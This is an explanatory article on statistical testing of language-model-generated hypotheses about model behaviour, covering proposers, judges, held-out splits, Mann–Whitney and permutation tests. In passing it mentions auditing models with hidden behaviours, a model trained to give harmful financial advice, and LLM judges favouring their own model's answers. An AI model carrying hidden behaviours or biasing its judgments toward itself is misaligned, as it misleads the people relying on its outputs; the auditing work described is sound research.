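# Validating automatically generated hypotheses about language model behaviour

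## What these hypotheses are and where they come from

A behavioural hypothesis is a plain-language statement about when or how a language model behaves, precise enough to check against the model's outputs. One example is "The new version adds warnings more often than the old one." The statement "The new version is more mature" is too vague to qualify, because nobody could say which outputs would count against it.

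Developers mostly assess language models with fixed sets of tests. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) points out that such tests can only detect what their designers meant them to measure. Retraining a model may therefore change its tone, habits or typical mistakes without any test detecting the change. The evidence of such changes is in thousands of free-form answers, more than most people will read carefully, so researchers have a second language model, the proposer, read samples of the answers and write hypotheses about them. A third model, the judge, then reads individual responses and scores how well each one fits a given hypothesis. The hypotheses need testing because the proposer's statements tend to be fluent and plausible whether or not they are true.

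### Three kinds of hypothesis

Many hypotheses describe a difference between two models. Kempf and colleagues compared the preview and stable releases of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between users and chatbots. One resulting hypothesis was that the preview release uses tables to organise information more than the stable release. A text search supported this, finding tables in 13.9% of the preview's answers and 0.7% of the stable release's. Other differences are stranger and harder to count. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) compared a Llama model with a copy in which they had overwritten ten facts. One hypothesis was that the edited copy describes entertainers as political figures, often with ties to the USSR or Albania.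 One of the overwritten facts involved Tirana, the Albanian capital.

A hypothesis can also name a condition under which a single model fails. In *PROBELLM*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) distinguish a failure case, one input that the model gets wrong, from a failure mode, a recurring pattern of errors across related inputs. Their search found a cluster of errors by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on hyperfine splitting in EPR spectroscopy, a technique for studying unpaired electrons. The hypothesis is that GPT-5.2 tends to answer questions on this subject incorrectly, including ones that nobody has asked it yet.

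The third kind of hypothesis describes what an internal feature responds to. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, from which researchers can extract many features, each of which responds only to some kinds of text. A typical description is "mentions of dogs". These descriptions are about the inside of the model, but people check them in much the same way as claims about outputs. In *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026), a language model wrote a description of a feature from the texts that activated it most strongly. In a second call, a language model received the description and ten shuffled texts, five of which activated the feature, and had to pick out those five.

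### From responses to scored statements

Pope and colleagues built their pipeline to audit modified models, and its steps follow a typical order. They send the same prompts to the original and modified models with the same sampling settings, so that differences in the responses cannot come from differences in the prompts. They group the prompts by meaning and set some aside in each group as held-out data. They usually show the proposer 20 pairs of responses from the remaining prompts, the discovery data. The proposer then writes one statement about how the two models differ.

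The judge then receives the hypothesis and a single held-out prompt with one model's response, without being told which model wrote it. It scores from 0 to 100 how closely the response matches the behaviour that the hypothesis attributes to one model rather than the other. If the hypothesis is true and the judge is competent, that model's responses should score higher, and a statistical test shows whether the gap is larger than chance would explain. Proposing and testing a hypothesis costs about nine US cents, so a team can easily produce hundreds.

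Kempf and colleagues instead have their judge compare both responses to a prompt side by side and decide whether the behaviour applies more to model A, more to model B, or to neither. From these verdicts they compute frequency, the share of prompts on which the behaviour shows up at all, and accuracy, the share of those prompts on which it shows up in the model named in the hypothesis. The two can differ widely. For a Qwen model that other researchers had trained on risky financial advice, the hypothesis that it gives harmful advice had an accuracy of 100% and a frequency of 3.4%, or about 17 of 500 held-out prompts.

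### How proposers arrive at a statement

The simplest method is direct prompting, which means putting samples from two groups of texts into one prompt and asking a model what distinguishes them. Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) note in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* that a model can take in and reason over only a few examples at a time, so the hypotheses it proposes depend heavily on which examples it is given.

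Clustering allows hypotheses to draw on more data. Kempf and colleagues have a language model note the differences between two models' responses to each of 1,000 prompts. An embedding model converts each note into a list of numbers, with similar lists for notes with similar meanings, and an algorithm groups the similar notes. A language model then summarises each group as one hypothesis about whichever of the two models most of the group's notes describe. The same procedure works on a single model if the note-taking model lists ten or twenty notable features of each transcript instead of differences. A note has to recur before it becomes a hypothesis, which filters out one-off oddities but not mistakes that the note-taking model makes every time.

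Another method uses sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that learns to represent a model's activations as a combination of a few entries from a very large dictionary, and to reconstruct the activations from those entries. Because only a few entries can be active at once, each tends to correspond to one recognisable concept. These entries are the features described above. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, used a dictionary of 65,536 entries. To label an entry, a language model compares ten phrases that activate it with ten that do not. The researchers then run several models' answers through one "reader" model and count how often each feature activates on each model's answers. They found that xAI's Grok-4 clarifies ambiguities in a question more often than nine other leading models. *BehaviorBox* (2025)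 uses sparse autoencoders for a related task, finding slices of text on which one model performs better or worse than another.

Movva and colleagues turned the idea into a general method, HypotheSAEs, for finding what in a text predicts some outcome. It has three steps:

1. Train a sparse autoencoder on embeddings of the texts.
2. Keep the few features that best predict the outcome, by means of a regression that sets most coefficients to zero.
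3. Have a language model describe each surviving feature, from ten texts that activate it strongly and ten that activate it weakly.

For news headlines, where the outcome was clicks, the hypotheses included that mentioning surprise or shock raises clicks and that asking the reader a direct question lowers them. The outcome could also be which of two models wrote a text. Across three real datasets, 45 of the method's 60 hypotheses remained significant on held-out data, compared with at most 24 of 60 for any of the three rival methods.

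Some of that loss can occur in the step from feature to words, and Movva and colleagues put a bound on it. Let the outcome lie between 0 and 1, and let S(feature) be the gap in its average between texts on which the feature is on and texts on which it is off. Let S(label) be the same gap between texts that fit the written description and texts that do not. Then

S(label) ≥ S(feature) − δ,

where δ measures the mismatch between description and feature. For features that are rarely on, δ is close to 1 minus the lower of two rates: how often the feature is on when the description fits, and how often the description fits when the feature is on. Suppose a feature has a gap of 0.30 and the lower rate is 80%. The bound then guarantees a gap of only about 0.10 for the hypothesis that people will actually read.

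It is unsettled whether autoencoders propose better hypotheses than plain language models. Jiang and colleagues reported that autoencoders found larger differences at a half to an eighth of the cost. Kempf and colleagues improved the clustering method and found that the two methods' hypotheses were about equal in accuracy and frequency, though worded differently. For example, where clustering gave "uses tables", the autoencoder gave more use of the pipe and hyphen characters that draw a table. The autoencoder's narrower wording is easier to count but less useful to a reader.

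The last group of proposers consists of agents, which choose their own inputs instead of reading a fixed sample. *FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) gave an agent access to functions with known rules, such as one that returns the capital of any country outside South America. The agent picked inputs, observed the outputs and revised its description. The best agent at the time failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately, and descriptions often captured the general rule but missed the local exception. Newer agents investigate whole models. *AuditBench* (2026) provides 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and an agent that questions a model over several turns before naming its hidden behaviour.

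Measurements suggest that hypotheses need further checking even when the agent that proposed them has run its own experiments. In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran five methods driven by language models, ranging from asking the target model about itself to using an investigator agent that keeps a research log. In all five, the agent judged whether it had discovered a behaviour, without using a statistical test. The researchers then tried to replicate each reported behaviour with 100 new queries, and estimated false discovery rates (the expected share of false hypotheses among those reported) of roughly 0.4 to 0.95.

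### A running example

In an invented example, a company has an old and a new version of a model. Each version answers the same 1,200 prompts, which fall into six subsets of 200: health, law, travel, history, coding and creative writing. Half of each subset is discovery data and half is held-out data. A proposer writes ten hypotheses for each subset, 60 in all. It bases each hypothesis on 20 response pairs, where a pair is the old and the new answer to one prompt. One hypothesis from the health subset is that the new version adds warnings more often than the old one.

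### Null hypothesis, p-value and AUC

A statistical test starts from the null hypothesis, which is that the proposed effect does not exist. For the warnings, the null hypothesis is that the judge's scores for the two versions follow the same distribution. For a claim about one model, the null hypothesis usually contains a threshold. In an example from Madras and colleagues, it is that a model asked to summarise a famous novel exceeds 100 words at most 20% of the time. To support the behavioural hypothesis, the tester has to show that the data would be surprising if the null hypothesis were true.

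AUC measures how well the judge's scores separate the two versions. It is the probability that a random response from one version scores higher than a random response from the other, with a tie counting as half. Suppose the judge scores responses for the presence of warnings, giving three new responses 80, 60 and 40, and three old responses 50, 30 and 20. The new response scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, all except 40 against 50, so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89. An AUC of 0.5 is what guessing would give, and 1 means perfect separation.

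The p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if the null hypothesis is true. In the small example, a true null hypothesis would mean that chance alone determines which three of the six scores belong to the new version. Those three can be chosen in 20 equally likely ways. Only two of these give an AUC of 8/9 or more (the one that occurred and the one in which the new version has 80, 60 and 50), so the p-value is 2/20, or 0.10. This is a small example of the Mann–Whitney test, which Pope and colleagues run on their judge's scores. Perfect separation would give 1/20, or 0.05, so comparing three responses with three others can never produce a p-value below 0.05.

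A p-value of 0.10 means that if there were no effect, data at least this extreme would turn up 10% of the time. People often misread it as a 10% chance that the hypothesis is false. AUC measures the size of an effect, which a p-value does not, since with enough responses a very slight difference yields a tiny p-value. Pope and colleagues found an average AUC of 0.94 when they instructed one copy of a model to adopt a persona, and about 0.59 for the faint side effects of making a model forget Harry Potter.

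### Four ways a hypothesis can be spurious

**Chance.** Twenty response pairs may happen to include several in which only the new version gave a warning. Testing on fresh data helps, but a false hypothesis can still pass by chance. If all 60 hypotheses in the running example were false, and the company accepted every one with a p-value below 0.05, about three would pass on average.

Judging error can also produce a false hypothesis. For example, the judge might give high warning scores to any long or formal answer. If the new version simply writes longer answers, it would score higher even without giving more warnings. More data would not help, because the same mistake would recur in every batch. Pope and colleagues treat their judge as a noisy measuring device that depends on the model behind it, and Kempf and colleagues want people to verify important hypotheses by hand.

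A hypothesis may reflect a peculiarity of one dataset. For example, if most of the health prompts came from a forum about drug doses, the new version may add warnings on those prompts and on few others. In the Harry Potter case, Pope and colleagues compared the same two models on two kinds of prompts. They confirmed none of 135 hypotheses on prompts about personality and values, and an average of 10 out of 50 on prompts that ask the model to complete a factual text.

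**A hypothesis can name the wrong cause.** The new version may really add more warnings to health answers, but the trigger might be the name of a medicine in the prompt, or a worried tone, rather than the topic of health. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) use an agent that edits prompts to find out what drives a behaviour, but they still expect many of its explanations to be partly wrong. Hypotheses about two models carry a similar risk, because a proposer often puts tone, style and content into one sentence. The whole sentence may then pass the test even if the judge can tell the models apart by only one of these.

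## Why the data that suggested a hypothesis cannot test it

A proposer looks for a statement that fits the examples in its prompt, and it will usually find one whether or not the two models differ. Suppose the old and new versions in the running example behave identically, each adding a warning to a random 30% of its health answers. In about 11% of samples of 20 response pairs, the new version's answers will still contain at least four more warnings than the old version's. If a proposer could notice 50 such habits, all equally common and unrelated to each other, five or six of them would show a gap of this size in a typical sample.

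The proposer reads the 20 pairs, notices one of these gaps and turns it into a hypothesis that correctly describes those pairs. The hypothesis will pass a check against the same 20 pairs whether or not it is true of the model, because the proposer wrote it to fit them. An observation supports a hypothesis only if it would be less likely if the hypothesis were false. A false hypothesis can fail on new prompts, because a gap that arose by chance would recur there only by chance.

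### The best of 60 worthless hypotheses

Picking the best score from a long list inflates that score even if nobody looked at the data while writing the list. Suppose that all 60 hypotheses in the running example are worthless, with a true AUC of 0.5, and that the judge scores each of them on 20 response pairs, or 40 texts. Chance will push the measured AUCs above or below 0.5. The typical size of this deviation is the standard error, for which Pope and colleagues give the formula

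SE = √((m + n + 1) / (12mn)),

where m and n are the numbers of responses from the two versions. With 20 from each, the standard error is √(41/4,800), or about 0.092. The highest of 60 independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average about 2.3 standard errors above the mean. The best of the 60 hypotheses should therefore score about 0.5 + 2.3 × 0.092, or 0.71. Taken alone, that score has a p-value of about 0.01. On fresh data the same hypothesis should score about 0.50.

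The chance that at least one of the 60 has a p-value below 0.05 is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. Both figures rise with the number of hypotheses:

| Worthless hypotheses tried | Average best AUC on 20 pairs | Chance that at least one has p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 5% |
| 10 | 0.64 | 40% |
| 60 | 0.71 | 95% |
| 1,000 | 0.80 | over 99.9% |

These figures assume that the scores are independent, which is not quite true in the running example. The ten hypotheses from one subset each use 20 of only 100 pairs, so some of them share examples, and some may be nearly equivalent. Such overlap usually lowers both figures. In the extreme case, 60 paraphrases of one statement amount to a single try, and the chance of a false pass falls to 5%. The expected number of false passes is three whether or not the scores are independent.

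Selection also makes true hypotheses look better than they are, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse. Suppose a hypothesis has a true AUC of 0.60, and the company reports only hypotheses with a p-value below 0.05. With 20 pairs, that requires a measured AUC of about 0.65. The hypothesis would reach that threshold less than 30% of the time, and when it did, its measured AUC would average about 0.71. The company could not distinguish this modest real effect from the best of 60 worthless hypotheses using the discovery data alone.

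### Why a stricter threshold does not help

A smaller p-value threshold would correct for the company's 60 tests, but not for the proposer having read the examples before it wrote the hypotheses. The simplest correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests, so each hypothesis would need a p-value below about 0.0008. This doesn't account for the many other hypotheses the proposer could have written if the examples had been different. Suppose that each written hypothesis is in effect the best-fitting of 1,000 independent, worthless statements. Each would then have a 57% chance of passing the corrected test, and about 34 of the 60 would pass.

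Nobody knows how many other statements the proposer could have written, and correcting for every possible sentence would be safe but useless. If a statement separated 20 new responses perfectly from 20 old ones, its p-value would be about 1 in 138 billion, because there are that many ways to choose 20 texts out of 40. Once the correction allows for more than about 7 billion statements, even perfect separation is not significant. Five words from a vocabulary of 1,000 already make a million billion strings. Most of these are nonsense and many of the others mean the same thing, so the right number is smaller, but there is no good way to estimate how much smaller. With fresh data, the number of alternatives doesn't matter, because the statement was fixed before the data was collected.

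The condition in a hypothesis can also introduce selection. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* gives the example of researchers who find no overall change in how often a group of neurons fire, then sort the neurons by their initial activity and find that the quiet ones became more active. The same thing can happen with the hypothesis "the new version adds warnings where the old version left them out". If both versions put warnings in a random half of their answers, the new version will give a warning on half of the prompts where the old one gave none, which is a gap of 50 percentage points on those prompts even though the models are identical.

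Held-out data would not reveal this error, because the condition would select on random variation there too. The condition has to be based on something other than the responses that the judge scores, such as the topic of the prompt or a separate batch of answers from the old version.

### Circular analysis in neuroscience

Brain imaging had this problem long before language models did, because a scanner records activity at around 100,000 locations and researchers usually analyse only a few of them closely. In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (2009), Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues describe "double dipping", using the same data to select what to analyse and then to analyse it. They examined all 134 functional MRI studies published in five leading journals in 2008 and found at least one such analysis in 42% of them. Another 14% gave too little detail to tell.

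Their main demonstration used brain scans of people who judged whether pictured objects were animate in one task and whether they were pleasant in another. The researchers used all the scanning runs to pick out locations that responded differently between conditions, and only then divided the runs into a training half and a test half. A simple classifier seemed able to tell from brain activity which task a person was doing, with over 90% accuracy. The same procedure gave equivalent results on random numbers.

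When the researchers selected the locations without using the test half, accuracy fell to chance both for the random numbers and for the task in the real scans. Accuracy for the category of the picture fell to about 75%, which was still significant. The first analysis had also separated training data from test data, but only after the researchers had selected the locations. A company makes the same mistake if it shows its proposer responses to all 1,200 prompts and then sets half of them aside for testing.

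In a second demonstration, Kriegeskorte and colleagues simulated a brain region that responds equally to conditions A and B and not at all to condition D. They located the region by comparing A with D, using a strict test that corrected for the number of locations, and then compared A with B on the same data. In 20 of 100 simulations, the region appeared to respond more strongly to A than to B at the 5% level, four times the expected false positive rate. Reusing the data that selected a region can therefore produce false results, even when the selection test is strict and the region is real.

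### How much survives on fresh data

Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, built D5, an early system that proposes hypotheses about how two collections of texts differ. D5 filtered its hypotheses on its discovery data before its designers checked a few on fresh data. They split each collection into an exploration half and a validation half. They showed GPT-3 up to 25 texts per collection at a time from the exploration half, beginning with those that a classifier found easiest to tell apart, so the examples exaggerated the difference between the collections from the start.

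GPT-3 wrote 60 candidate hypotheses. Another language model, Flan-T5, judged which texts in the exploration half fitted each candidate. The system kept the candidates with a p-value below 0.001. Across 675 pairs of collections, it kept 3,296 candidates. If GPT-3 proposed 60 candidates in each direction for every pair, about 4% passed.

Zhong and colleagues then picked 21 of these descriptions by hand, partly because they looked likely to reach a small p-value on a sample of fewer than 200 texts. They paid crowd workers to judge texts from the validation half, and 13 of the 21 held up. Each description's score was the share of texts fitting it in one collection minus the share in the other. All 13 scored lower than in the exploration half, and their average fell from 0.29 to 0.12. For example, the score for "mentions lack of legroom", from a comparison of airline reviews, fell from 0.38 to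 0.16.

Selection alone does not explain the drop, because the judge also changed. The p-values from the exploration half imply standard errors of about 0.02 for most of the 13 scores, so chance can explain only a small part of the drop. Most of it probably comes from differences between Flan-T5's and the crowd workers' judgements of which texts fit a description. To measure the selection effect alone, the same judge would have to score the same hypotheses on both halves.

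Pope and colleagues' results show how many hypotheses survive, but not how far their scores fall. Their proposer wrote 135 hypotheses about each of three modified models, using the same bank of prompts about personality and values. On held-out prompts, an average of 108 passed for a model that developers had retrained on another model's reasoning, 41 for a model with ten overwritten facts, and zero for a model made to forget Harry Potter. The proposer had described a difference in all 405 cases. Some of the failed hypotheses may still be true, because even with 400 judgments per hypothesis, the first one to pass needs an AUC of about 0.60. But an untested hypothesis is clearly very weak evidence that there is a difference to find, which also fits the high false discovery rates that Madras and colleagues measured for untested reports.

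The gap can also be close to zero. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) compared six frontier models using labels for different kinds of response. It settled the labels after a reading of 20 items in each category and then applied them to 80 more. Leaving out the first 20 items changed no rate by more than 4.2 percentage points. Of 330 comparisons between models, 112 were significant in both the full sample and the held-out items. Another 12 were significant only in the full sample, probably because the held-out sample was smaller, since the underlying rates hardly changed.

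This work involved much less selection than a proposer's does. A label such as "partial compliance" describes a kind of response and is not a prediction about which model gives it more often. The researchers also counted all 330 comparisons instead of picking the most striking, and the first 20 items were only a fifth of the full sample.

### The cost of setting data aside

Splitting the data leaves fewer prompts for the test and so makes it less sensitive, but the loss is smaller than people might expect. Suppose the company is testing a hypothesis from the health subset and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at a p-value below 0.05. By Pope and colleagues' planning formula, the true AUC would need to be about 0.57 if the test used all 200 health prompts, and about 0.60 if it used only the 100 held-out prompts.

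In 1975, the statistician David Cox calculated how much statistical power data splitting loses in a simple case, as recounted in *A note on data splitting with e-values* (Vovk, 2020). There are several populations, at most one of which has an average above zero. The analyst uses part of the data to choose the population with the highest average, and tests only that one on the rest. Cox compared this with an "exact" test, which takes the highest average in all the data and corrects for the number of populations. With ten populations, a fairly strong effect and a 1% significance level, the exact test found the right population 82% of the time, while splitting, with 40% of the data used for choosing, found it 64% of the time. Overall, Cox put the efficiency of splitting at about 80%.

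The exact test works only because the analyst knows that there are ten populations. Nobody knows the corresponding number for a proposer, so the company cannot choose the more powerful test. Faraway (2013), in *Does Data Splitting Improve Prediction?*, reaches a similar conclusion about predictive models: splitting is preferable when reusing data does a lot of harm. That harm is probably greatest with a proposer that can write any sentence in the language. Data are also much easier to collect here than in brain imaging, since a team that needs more responses can usually send the models more prompts. The objection is strongest when the prompts themselves are rare, as with the logs of an unusual incident.

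In cross-fitting, the company proposes hypotheses on the first half of the data and tests them on the second, then swaps the halves and combines the results. *Evaluating Black-Box Classifiers via Stable Adaptive Two-Sample Inference* (2026) sets out such a procedure for a classifier that learns to tell two kinds of data apart, with a rank-based test of its AUC. Cross-fitting recovers some of the power lost to splitting, but the test is valid only if the learning procedure is stable, which roughly means that changing one data point barely changes the classifier. A proposer may well be unstable, since changing a single example can lead it to write a different sentence.

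Even a stable proposer would produce different lists of sentences from the two halves of the data, and the company would still test each sentence on only one half. The combined result could show that the versions differ, but not that any particular sentence is true.

Cox also objected to splitting because two analysts with the same data and the same method can get different answers if they split at random. Vovk simulated this by splitting each of ten datasets 100 times. For effects of medium strength, whether a dataset gave a significant result depended heavily on the split. Vovk's remedy is to replace p-values with e-values, a measure of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true. An e-value of 10 corresponds roughly to a p-value of 0.01. An analyst can average the e-values from many splits, which makes the result depend much less on how the data were split.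 However, a proposer would generate new sentences for each split, so the average would again show only whether the versions differ at all. To test individual sentences, it is simpler to make one split before the proposer runs and keep to it.

### What discovery data can still do

A hypothesis that fails on its own discovery data is hardly worth testing further. Those examples favour it more than any others will, so failure on them is strong evidence against it, though success is almost no evidence for it. Kempf and colleagues first run their judge on the discovery data and drop any hypothesis for which the verdicts point to the wrong model, then test the rest on held-out prompts. The share that remains after the first step shows how often the proposer's hypotheses are consistent with the data they came from.

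This kind of filtering improves a proposer's output. Zhong and colleagues built 300 artificial problems with known answers and had GPT-4 propose hypotheses for them. A randomly chosen candidate was correct 8% of the time, while the candidate the judge scored highest was correct 27% of the time. That is a large gain, but the highest-scoring candidate was still wrong in nearly three quarters of the problems.

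Discovery data can also help to rewrite hypotheses. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Generation with Large Language Models*, had a model use its hypotheses to predict, for example, which of two tweets got more retweets. They ranked the hypotheses by accuracy on up to 200 training examples, with a bonus for those they had tried less often. They pooled the examples that enough of the leading hypotheses got wrong, and the model later used this pool to write new hypotheses. They could reuse the training examples freely because they measured final accuracy on 300 separate examples. A company can do the same with its discovery data, and each hypothesis it drops at this stage is one fewer to correct for when it tests the rest on held-out data.

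## Setting up a test on held-out data

A held-out test has four steps: split the data, fix the hypotheses, have a judge score responses without knowing which model wrote them, and test whether the scores differ by more than chance would explain. Pope and colleagues follow this order, with the judge scoring between 80 and 400 held-out responses per hypothesis.

### Splitting by prompt

A model's answers to the same prompt usually differ in wording but share most of their content. Suppose the company collects ten answers per version to each health prompt and puts five on each side of the split. Some of the prompts are about painkillers, and the proposer notices that the new version warns about alcohol. The judge then finds the same warnings in the held-out answers, because they respond to the same painkiller prompts. The hypothesis is about health prompts in general, but the result shows only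 that the difference recurs when the models answer the same prompts again.

Pope and colleagues therefore keep all responses to a prompt on the same side of the split. The same rule should cover prompts that are near copies of each other, such as paraphrases, prompts built from one template, questions about one document, and conversations by one user, who may paste the same instructions into dozens of chats. The company should label each family of related prompts and randomly assign whole families to discovery or held-out data. Assigning families separately within each subset keeps all six topics in both halves.

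It is easy to choose the wrong family. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) first split template-generated maths problems by template. But the templates came from 100 original questions, each of which appeared at two or three levels of difficulty. In each of 20 random splits, at least 28 of the roughly 35 questions on one side also appeared on the other. Qiu then split by original question. The main result, about scores from single attempts, barely changed. For a correction to scores based on 16 attempts, the 95% intervals contained the true value 76% of the time, down from 80%. Part of that drop may be because the new split used fewer distinct questions. The leak did little harm here, but Qiu had to redo the split to find that out.

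One check is to find the most similar discovery prompt for each held-out prompt and read the closest matches. It is safer still to set the held-out prompts aside and generate no responses to them until the hypotheses are final, so that nobody can see the responses early. When the company does generate them, it has to make sure it is still querying the same two versions with the same settings.

### Freezing the hypotheses

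Before anyone opens the held-out data, the company should write down the exact wording of each hypothesis, its predicted direction and how it will measure the behaviour. If someone reads a few held-out answers and changes "adds warnings" to "adds warnings about drug interactions", those answers become discovery data for the new hypothesis.

The direction matters because the test is one-sided, counting only evidence that the new version scores higher. Picking the direction after seeing the scores raises the chance of a false pass from 5% to 10%. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, some of Pope and colleagues' hypotheses described two kinds of error in wording that left the direction ambiguous or reversed it. The judge could still tell the models apart, but it matched them to the descriptions the wrong way round, so the AUC fell below 0.5 and the hypotheses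 failed. This was the right result, because a reader would have drawn the wrong conclusion from them. The company can correct such a hypothesis, but it then needs new data to test it.

The measure has to match the wording of the hypothesis. "More often" is a claim about the share of answers that contain a warning. If the judge scores how strongly each answer warns, the hypothesis could pass because the new version's warnings are longer, even if they are no more frequent. The company should either ask the judge a yes-or-no question or change the hypothesis to "warns more strongly". The result also depends on how much of each answer the judge reads. Pope and colleagues capped responses at 112 tokens, or roughly 80 words, to save memory and money. With that cap, the judge would not see a warning in the last paragraph of a long answer.

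The written record should also name the judge model and its prompt, the p-value threshold, the number of judgments, and what happens when the judge returns no usable score. The number of judgments is easy to overlook, but fixing it in advance guards against stopping early. If the company checks the p-value after each 20% of the judgments and stops as soon as it falls below 0.05, the chance of a false pass rises from 5% to about 13%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) recommends that developers register similar decisions before safety tests, so that they cannot reframe the results afterwards. For internal work, a dated file that nobody can edit is probably enough.

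### Hiding the models from the judge

The hypotheses of Pope and colleagues refer to the models only as "Model 1" and "Model 2", and the judge's scores run from 0 (definitely Model 2) to 100 (definitely Model 1). The judge sees equal numbers of responses from the two models, which makes the test more precise. With 90 responses from one model and 10 from the other, the standard error of the AUC is about as large as with 18 from each.

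Model names can change a judge's scores a great deal. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), false model names shifted preference scores by up to 50 percentage points. The name Claude raised scores and the name Gemini lowered them, whichever model had written the text. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, found that labels can bias scores without naming a model. Ten judges scored work higher when it was labelled as their own and lower when it was labelled as another model's, regardless of its real source. The company should therefore avoid "old version" and "new version" in the text that the judge reads, since a judge may expect newer models to be more careful.

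Hiding the models' names from a judge still leaves their writing style visible. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight judges ranked eight models' answers to medical questions. With the names hidden, they still favoured their own model's answers by about 1.2 places, and revealing the names changed this by less than 0.1. Chae and colleagues found no such preference in blind scoring, but their judges rated selections from a shared list of story constraints, which carry no writing style. A judge unrelated to both models is therefore safer. It also helps to delete material that could identify a model but is irrelevant to the hypothesis. For example, Pope and colleagues tested one model that wrote out its reasoning before answering, and they removed the reasoning before judging.

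### What the Mann–Whitney test computes

The Mann–Whitney test and the AUC use the same count. Suppose the judge scores 50 responses from the new version and 50 from the old, which gives 2,500 pairs of one new and one old response. The test statistic, U, is the number of pairs in which the new response scores higher, with ties counting as half. Dividing U by 2,500 gives the AUC.

Software computes U from ranks instead of comparing every pair. It ranks all the scores from lowest to highest, adds up the ranks of the new version's m responses and subtracts m(m + 1)/2, the smallest total those ranks could have. In the earlier example, the new scores were 80, 60 and 40 and the old scores were 50, 30 and 20, so the new responses have ranks 6, 5 and 3. These add up to 14, and subtracting 6 gives U = 8, which means the new response scored higher in 8 of the 9 pairs.

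The six scores could be assigned to the versions in 20 ways, few enough to list. With 100 scores there are about 10²⁹ ways, so Pope and colleagues use a normal approximation, based on how many standard errors the AUC lies above 0.5. If the new version has the higher score in 1,600 of the 2,500 pairs, the AUC is 0.64. The standard error is 0.058, which puts the AUC 2.4 standard errors above 0.5 and gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.008.

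The test uses only the order of the scores, so the result is the same whether a judge spreads them from 0 to 100 or keeps them between 60 and 80. Pope and colleagues also tried a scale from 0 to 10 and found that the AUCs hardly changed. A coarse scale produces more ties, though, as does a judge that mostly answers in round numbers. In simulations for *A note on the Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney test and tied observations* (2024), Neuhäuser and Ruxton found that it is better to keep tied values, which some statisticians have recommended dropping, and preferably to use an exact test, which works from the possible assignments instead of the normal curve.

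### Two responses to one prompt are not independent

The Mann–Whitney test assumes that all scores are independent. The company has two responses to each of 100 held-out health prompts. It could score all 200, but they come in related pairs. Both versions will probably include warnings when asked about chemotherapy and omit them when asked about stretching.

The simplest remedy is to score one response per prompt. The company picks 50 of the prompts at random, scores the new version's answers to those, and scores the old version's answers to the other 50. As long as the prompts come from different families, the 100 scores are then independent and the Mann–Whitney test applies. But half the responses go unused.

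The alternative is to score both responses and run a permutation test within prompts. If the two versions behave identically, it is pure chance which of the two responses to a prompt carries the label "new", so swapping the labels should make no systematic difference. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) uses the same reasoning to compare a model's answers to an original and an altered prompt. The procedure is short:

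1. Calculate the average difference between the new and old scores across all prompts.
2. For each prompt, swap the two labels with probability 0.5, and calculate the average difference again.
3. Repeat the second step 10,000 times, and count how often the result is at least as large as the real difference. Call this count c.
4. The p-value is (c + 1)/10,001.

*Investigating the Impact of Learner Errors on Social Bias* (2026) gives a two-sided version of this procedure, which also counts large differences in the opposite direction. The number of repetitions limits how small the p-value can be. With 1,000 repetitions, it cannot fall below about 0.001, so no hypothesis could meet a threshold of 0.05/60, or about 0.00083.

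The permutation test is often much more sensitive because it compares responses to the same prompt. Suppose the new version scores five points higher on every prompt, while scores range from 5 to 90 across prompts. Two responses to different prompts then usually differ mainly because of the prompts, so the AUC is only slightly above 0.5, even though the new version scores higher on all 100 prompts. If the two scores for a prompt have a correlation of 0.5, 100 pairs measure the average difference as precisely as 400 independent scores. An ordinary Mann–Whitney test on the pairs would usually not produce false passes, but it would lose this extra sensitivity.

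Many responses per prompt create a more serious problem. They show precisely how the versions differ on those prompts, but say little about other prompts. If the new version warns more on some health questions and less on others, with no difference overall, then 100 responses to each of 20 questions will probably give a "significant" result in whichever direction prevails among those 20. The standard correction is the effective sample size,

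effective n = n / (1 + (k − 1)ρ),

where k is the number of responses per prompt and ρ, the intraclass correlation, is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between prompts. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of flattery in Google's Gemini models, initially treated 8,830 responses to 350 prompts as independent. With a ρ of only 0.171, they were worth about 1,716 independent responses, and the reported confidence intervals were about 2.3 times too narrow. The main effects were large enough to survive the correction, which a subtle difference between two versions might not.

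Pope and colleagues usually collect one response per prompt, but TruthfulQA has only 817 questions, which they divide into 15 groups, so they collect 20 to 100 responses per question. A test with 400 judgments then uses each question at least seven times on average. Their split prevents leakage between the two sets, but the Mann–Whitney test still treats the repeated answers as independent. The p-values therefore support claims about those questions better than claims about similar questions.

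Families of prompts need the same treatment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) counts a prompt, its paraphrases and every response to any of them as one unit. In a permutation test, this means swapping the labels for a whole family at once. *FDE-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents on setting up software, does this with 14 families of related tasks, which gives 2¹⁴, or 16,384, possible combinations of swaps, few enough to check them all. A one-sided p-value below 0.00083 requires at least 11 families, however many prompts each contains, because ten families allow only 1,024 combinations and so a p-value no smaller than about 0.00098.

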